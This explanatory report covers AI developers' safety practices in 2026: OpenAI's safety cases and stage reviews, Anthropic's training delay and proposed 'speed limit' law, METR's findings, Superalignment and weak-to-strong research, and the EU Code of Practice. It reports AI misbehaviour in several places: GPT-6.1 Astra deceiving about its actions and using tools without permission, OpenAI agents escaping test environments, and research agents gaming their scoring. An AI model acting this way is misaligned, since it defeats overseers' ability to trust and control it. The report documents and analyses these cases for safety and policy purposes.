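Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Engineers would identify the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and change the design where necessary. Otherwise a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this danger with a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

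OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism. They apply before and during a run, when staff can still change the tasks and rewards, and the pre-mortems give people a reason to look for evidence against the claim. But the guidelines cover only RL, and a decision during pretraining to include dangerous material, or to use a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read, can affect every later stage. This is why Feakins and colleagues object to dividing the process into separate cases. OpenAI also still has not published a figure for acceptable risk.

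OpenAI's point about complexity explains why its safety cases may be less certain than those for an aircraft, whose engineers have long records of how parts fail. It is a weaker excuse for skipping steps such as listing hazards early or deciding in advance what level of risk is too high, because these steps are more useful when engineers know less.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October that AI firms are not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants them to operate like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human error. He mainly blames OpenAI's culture of rushing from one launch to the next, which would also put pressure on the managers who review safety cases.

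### Reviews at three stages and GPT-6.1 Astra

Under the stage-by-stage scheme of 18 November, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure the model is aligned. During internal deployment, employees can connect the model to the internet and company systems, so the model's own behaviour matters more.

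The arrangement lets staff learn from each stage before the risks increase. It is less clear who must approve each step. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee, but does not say which decisions must go to them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a model that OpenAI held back. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had cancelled its release after internal tests. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved in the September incident.

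Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The decline in its successor shows that evidence of one model's alignment can be a poor guide to the next model's, even when both come from the same developer. It also supports OpenAI's decision to test throughout training instead of relying on the previous model's record.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a large loss for safety. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also planned to reuse the base model for further RL and future GPT-6 models, so it could keep the result of the largest training stage and repeat only the later work.

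### What the new conditions cost

OpenAI's most precise figure is still its August estimate that monitoring uses about 20 percent of the computing power that runs the monitored models. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but the percentage does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. If monitored work used 40 percent of a developer's computing power, for example, monitoring would add 8 percent to the total. The share for OpenAI is not public.

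The attacks on OpenAI's own training environments also used a vast amount of computing power, according to Business Standard. Control Room's drawback is that if it fails, it blocks every request that research jobs send to a model, so a fault in the safety system can halt research even when no model has misbehaved.

Delays from pausing are hard to measure. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause after the Hugging Face incident had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Safety lead Mia Glaese said in August that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". Altman and Brockman later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing when they proposed shared limits for all developers.

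## Anthropic's delayed training run and its 14-day waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed a training run that had not yet begun. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI halted training that year after its agents escaped from their test environments. The essay also proposes a law to slow down every frontier developer.

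### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to better protect the new model's weights and improve the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff in recent months from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others were following them, including several of the most senior capabilities researchers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't show how many of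 the issues were serious.

Other measures apply to models that Anthropic has already trained. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers detect misuse better, and it delayed the full internal deployment of one model. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety work immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

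The timing is better than in 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard only after training Claude Opus 4. Security work done before January protects the new model starting on the first day of training.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because developers were using models to help build the next ones. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed AI agents doing harm well outside their task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that stronger misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months. He thought even "an extra year or two"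 before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment.

His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and then coordination with China. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

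Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong.

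### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

Some of the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR examined the company's research from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

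METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

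METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If the figure is right and the pace is 1.9 times the old one, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. People still directed the work, mostly using models as assistants.

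The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a faster individual does not make a whole company equally faster when experiments still take time to run.

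The benchmark figure has weaknesses too. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the pace could rise further if models take over more of the research. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in that conclusion.

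Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and its team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

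If the estimate is roughly right, models now improve about as much in one year as they once did in two, so developers have less time to build safeguards before they are needed.

### How a wait limits the speed of self-improvement

A developer that finishes a better model can immediately use it to help build the next one, so each generation may arrive sooner than the last. Amodei describes this process, recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. It ranges from routine uses that AI companies have had for years, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet build its successors this way but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it.

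A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. If AI could build its successor instantly, a 14-day wait after each model would limit a year to 26 generations, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four. The rule has little effect while building a model takes months, but it matters more as automation shortens the cycle. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the essay.

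The wait also gives people time to study a model before it influences the next one. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some expert attacks, but not for slower work such as METR's review, which took 11 weeks, or the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, which took eight.

Anthropic will have to decide which models the rule covers. Many small updates could add up to a large improvement even if none clearly "advances the frontier". The exemption for safety research is sensible because Amodei wants to speed up that work, but a better way of training a model to follow instructions may also make the model more capable.

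### What the delays amount to

If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by 2^(t/4) − 1 over t months, or about 8 percent in 14 days and 27 percent in six weeks. The table lists these figures alongside estimates by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) uses the group's model to estimate how much each measure would delay later milestones.

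| Measure | Growth in time horizon over a period of that length | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | 8% | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 27% | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | 41 to 67% | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

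The six-week delay looks more important than the 14-day wait by the growth figures, but less important by Lifland's estimates. The delay happens once, and research continues during it. Staff can test ideas on small models, improve their data and algorithms, and use what they learn in the January run, which may produce a better model than a November run would have. The wait applies to every new model, so its effect accumulates. But Lifland's estimates are uncertain. He thinks the model behind them slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay, and he calls it generous to assume that a 60- to 90-day wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

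Neither set of numbers measures how much safer a delay makes people. The percentages measure how much capability normally grows over a given period, not how much growth a delay prevents, and a longer time horizon does not correspond to a fixed amount of danger. The benefit depends on how people use the time. If Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing a security flaw that would have let someone steal the weights, the delay could be extremely valuable even if it slows progress by only two days. But six weeks may achieve almost nothing if the main danger is that nobody can tell whether a very capable model is deceiving its developers.

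### The proposed law

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. Amodei wants a rule that covers everyone because a company that waited three months after each model could soon fall behind rivals that didn't wait.

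His outline for Congress has five parts.

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
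4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
5. The law would slow frontier development more generally, for example by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last part would turn the if-then commitment into law and allow someone other than the developer to stop the work. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they had complied with the law.

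### Objections and replies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. Freedom Bunker reports that he objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature, but he would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a power to block models, though they would still decide which models it covers and when to extend it.

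Le Pogam also fears that large companies would write the rules and use them to shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers. The proposed rules would not affect most start-ups, since they don't train frontier models. A newcomer that did reach the frontier would face costs that established companies could bear more easily. But Amodei's positions on liability and state law would leave Anthropic exposed to lawsuits and further regulation, which a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request.

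Rivals may not slow down in the meantime. Google had released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and Constantin reports that Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's leap to self-improvement the day before Amodei's essay appeared. A federal law would bind Google too, but not Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, and he relies on chip export controls and other measures to preserve that lead. On Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait could use up most of a six-month lead before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

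Lifland instead wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, because he expects that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, more than any American lead can provide. He also prefers limits on the computing power developers use for AI research to rules based on capability thresholds. Such limits would cover the small experiments that continue when a company postpones one large run. Still, he welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it lets a developer practise the technique before it becomes more important.

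### The delay and the abandoned promise to pause

Nine months before the November delay, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. The delay shows that it was still willing to hold back a model without such a promise, despite the lost time. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, and the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, one day's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will harm the company in the long term.

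No threshold required Anthropic to delay the training run, though it had apparently reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is roughly a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Constantin reports that Anthropic said it had met this threshold some weeks before the essay. METR's findings come close to the threshold, and in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says that Anthropic appears to have crossed it.

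Under the policy in force until February, Anthropic would have had to pause until ASL-4 safeguards were ready if a model could dramatically accelerate progress, unless it used the exception that applied when competitors were less careful. The current policy requires a delay only in special cases, so Anthropic appears to have done more than it had to. Six weeks is still short compared with the remaining work, since most of the planned security improvements are not due until July 2027.

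The old promise also tied resuming work, at least in principle, to having the required safeguards in place. The new delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. Outsiders may learn in January that training has started, but they will need a published account from the company or its evaluators to judge whether Anthropic finished the work it had delayed training to do.

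## OpenAI's Superalignment programme and research on supervising stronger models

Anthropic postponed its training run partly to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The extra weeks help only if researchers have alignment methods that will work on that model. In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment programme to find such methods for models far more capable than any that existed, but closed it ten months later.

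### The problem of supervising a stronger model

Developers steer models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The original model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Training a model on human feedback works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. If reviewers reward code that only looks right, the model learns to produce it.

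In 2023 nobody had a model whose work was generally too hard for people to check, so researchers could not directly study how to supervise one. Most earlier work either was limited to theory and toy problems or examined people supervising the models then available, whose work they could still check.

### The programme of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. It set a goal of solving this problem within four years and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the new team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

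The Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a person at alignment research, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to align stronger systems. People would have to trust this first system, but they would have a better chance of checking it than of checking a superintelligence.

OpenAI wanted to use AI models to help people evaluate other models, and to study how models apply what they learn from supervised tasks to tasks people can't supervise. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside models. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

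### A small model as the teacher

Burns and colleagues on the Superalignment team published its best-known result in December 2023. Their three-step experiment used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman one.

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
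3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do the task.

The result is a score called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60 percent of answers right, and the large model gets 90 percent right after training on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A better training method that reaches 84 percent has a PGR of 0.8. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it does after training on correct answers. PGR does not measure safety, since the model with a PGR of 0.8 still gets 16 percent of answers wrong.

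Training rewards the student for copying its teacher's labels, including the mistakes, so it isn't obvious that the student should outperform the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model would already understand the task from pretraining, so that the labels only had to show it which task to do. They tested this on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

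| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of the best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even across very wide gaps, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% across small gaps | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped, especially for the largest students |
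| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

On the language tasks, a GPT-2-level teacher could bring GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. But the results were weakest for predicting preferences, which is what reward models do and so the task closest to how developers align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

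The researchers also found that when the student model was much more capable than its teacher, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the teacher's errors. This happened before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have improved the results, but finding that point required the correct answers, which a person supervising a superhuman model would not have.

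### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the problem it modelled. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human judgements might learn to reproduce human mistakes. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their teachers' errors less often than smaller ones did.

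The second is that the large models' pretraining text contained examples of people doing similar tasks. A superhuman model may have abilities that no person has demonstrated, and these may be harder to bring out with human labels. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this with image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. When trained on labels from an older image classifier, these models still did much better than the classifier. This is encouraging, although classifying pictures is well within human ability.

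### How the programme ended

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike resigned within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*) and gave his reasons on 17 May. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OODA Loop quotes him saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

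Four days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team's computing budget had never come close to 20 percent, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI divided its computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

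Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly. The sources differed on when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence after Altman returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to rise to "match the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based more on rigorously testing models under development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. But testing can reveal a problem only once the model exists, and by then it may be too late to research a fix. By August, Burns and two of his main co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu, had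 also left, according to Fortune (2024).

### Why the compute pledge was hard to enforce

OpenAI's pledge of resources included a number, but one of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how to count it. It might have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. That ambiguity would make the pledge hard to check, even though a pledge of resources, unlike an if-then commitment, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous before the promise falls due.

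If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023, 20 percent each year would come to 80 units over four years, while 5 percent a year would come to 20. The pledge also covered only the compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, 20 units a year would fall from 20 percent of the total in the first year to less than 1 percent in the fourth. If most of the compute could come in the fourth year, nobody could prove before 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge.

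In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The reports therefore give stronger evidence that the Superalignment team did not get 20 percent than they give about how much compute OpenAI used on the problem as a whole. OpenAI could have settled the total by publishing its own count, but the reporting mentions none.

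A pledge of computing power also takes resources from other work from the first day, whereas a promise to pause may never have to be kept. Every chip the team used was unavailable for products and for training the next model, so its leaders had to win the argument for their share every quarter. Kahn's sources thought that only Sutskever had enough standing to win it. A firmer pledge would have stated an amount in chip-hours, set a yearly schedule, required a public account and protected the budget from the managers competing for it. Anthropic's staffing estimate for ASL-3 security was easier to check, because a company can count employees and Anthropic published the result.

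Even when a company keeps a pledge to support research, that ensures only effort, not results. According to Leike and to Kahn's sources, the team still had useful experiments to run. If it had run out of them, OpenAI might have had good reason to spend less.

### Research since the programme closed

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), by researchers outside OpenAI, continues this work with a mathematical account of what limits the student. The teacher must perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. The student must not train too long on the teacher's labels, which fits what Burns and colleagues observed. Under certain assumptions, the student's advantage over its teacher is at least as large as their disagreement.

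OpenAI's idea of an automated alignment researcher has since reappeared at Anthropic, in work by some of the same people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that gives a model further training to reduce faults such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) addresses a harder task, improving weak-to-strong training itself.

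Leike and Kirchner were among the researchers on that project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, reaching a PGR of 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

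The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some of that 0.97 may come from choosing whatever happened to suit the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see if it worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.

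Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, a gain they could not distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew, but have not shown this.

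### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical task of reducing ten known faults in small models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. Agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

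Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, training that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 90 percent closes 75 percent of the gap. For each fault, they combined the results of three to five tests so that a method scored zero overall unless it improved every one.

The agents found methods that helped with all ten faults, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from those attempts.

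For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents, which could test and revise their ideas, while people submitted theirs untested. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85 percent for the agents and 20 percent for people, but the human figure is the average for six researchers' ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at only 20 percent. The model cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The study is good evidence that cheap, sustained trial and error works when a test can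 score the answer, but much weaker evidence that agents have better ideas than people.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to the Superalignment plan. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That set had only about 2,400 examples, but Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten faults. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive a long period of RL on other tasks.

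### Whether the findings carry over to later models

All this research uses present models to prepare for later ones, which may be fundamentally different. Later models may learn in new ways, hold knowledge no person has expressed, or recognise an experiment and behave well only while it lasts. The failed transfer to Sonnet 4 shows that a method that works on one model can fail on another, even when both have familiar designs. OpenAI faces a similar difficulty when it uses small training runs as evidence about a large one.

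*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related argument about automated alignment research. Much alignment work has no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. Agents working to satisfy human reviewers will tend to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. This could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

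Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems with the same weights may make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a flaw 20 percent of the time, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000, but five copies of one model might all miss it 20 percent of the time. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the August study avoids this problem by choosing faults that existing tests can score, so its success does not answer the objection.

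The best reply is that a finding from 2023 only has to hold for the next model, not for a superintelligence. Researchers can test the finding again on that model, correct it, and use the model to help with the one after. Burns and colleagues' chess results support this, because several small steps worked better than one large one. The Sonnet 5 experiment is a step of the same kind. Like Google DeepMind's early-warning tests, the reply assumes that capability will not jump too far between models.

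So far the steps have been short. Opus 4.8 scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's index, a gain the frontier makes in about six weeks at the pace from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Small chances of failure can also add up over many steps. If each model independently had a 95 percent chance of passing good alignment on to its successor, ten steps would all succeed only about 60 percent of the time. Burns and colleagues found that intermediate models helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on preferences.

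The reply depends most on noticing when a step has failed. Calculating performance gap recovered (PGR) requires correct answers to set the ceiling, and nobody will have them for work that no person can check. Researchers can come closer to that situation today by having non-experts supervise a strong model and experts grade the outcome, with no contact allowed between the two groups. Burns and colleagues suggested an extreme version with eight- or nine-year-olds as supervisors. Such tests would at least show how a model responds to human mistakes rather than a small model's.

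Some of this research carries over to new models even when a particular method does not. Wen and colleagues took their problem, their measure and one of their baselines from the 2023 paper, although the models had changed completely. This is a reasonable result for a programme that lasted ten months, and it is a reason to start such research early. However, an old result still needs to be tested again on the new model before anyone relies on it.

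Chen and colleagues expect the tests to become harder to run. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and others may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. They suggest training a system to predict the faults of each generation of models from what developers knew about the one before. Developers could try this system first on past generations, whose faults they already know.

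## Laws that ask developers to look ahead

Anthropic set the terms of its November delay itself, but the European Union and three American states have made parts of this kind of preparation legally required. Their laws mostly require developers to write and follow a safety plan, though developers largely decide how strict the plan is.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from their most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the chapter covered every frontier model at the time.

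The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) normally requires a developer to define tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model". The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier.

This addresses a gap in the company policies. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests one level ahead, and OpenAI had no written safeguards for its Critical level when it began to suspect that Astra had reached it. A developer that follows the Code should have at least an outline by then. But a few vague sentences might pass as a high-level description, so the outline could have little practical use.

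The Code also requires "estimates of timelines" for when a developer expects to have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The developer may give a range or a probability distribution and may draw on forecasts made with other companies, but must explain its assumptions. For example, a company whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks might see a 50 percent chance of reaching tier 3 within nine months. If the tier 3 safeguards take a year to build, the company should have started already. The Code requires the nine-month estimate but not the building time, so an official would have to ask how long the safeguards take to build to notice the problem.

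The Code requires a developer to include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and people getting round the safeguards. Similar factors determine how large Google's early-warning buffer has to be. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, but the developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

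A developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going ahead. Its report on each model must describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add.

### Whether anyone has published an estimate

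OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the Code gives no date or probability for reaching a higher tier. The Code allows this because a developer sends the full framework to the AI Office and may leave sensitive commercial information out of the published summary. A template based on the Code (METR, 2025) includes a section on estimated timelines to higher tiers, which a company could follow if it wanted to publish its estimates.

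Anthropic and Google have published looser forecasts outside the Code. Anthropic's models reportedly crossed the company's automated research threshold before the end of November 2026, weeks ahead of the earliest date in its October Roadmap. Google's models were still below the company's critical level for cyberattacks in February 2026, though in 2025 Google had thought one of them might reach it within months.

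Both forecasts were hedged, so neither was strictly wrong, but one put the date too late and the other too early. This supports the Code's preference for ranges and stated assumptions. It is also a reason to publish the estimates, at least after a delay, because outsiders cannot learn how reliable a company's forecasts are if only the AI Office reads them.

### Three state laws

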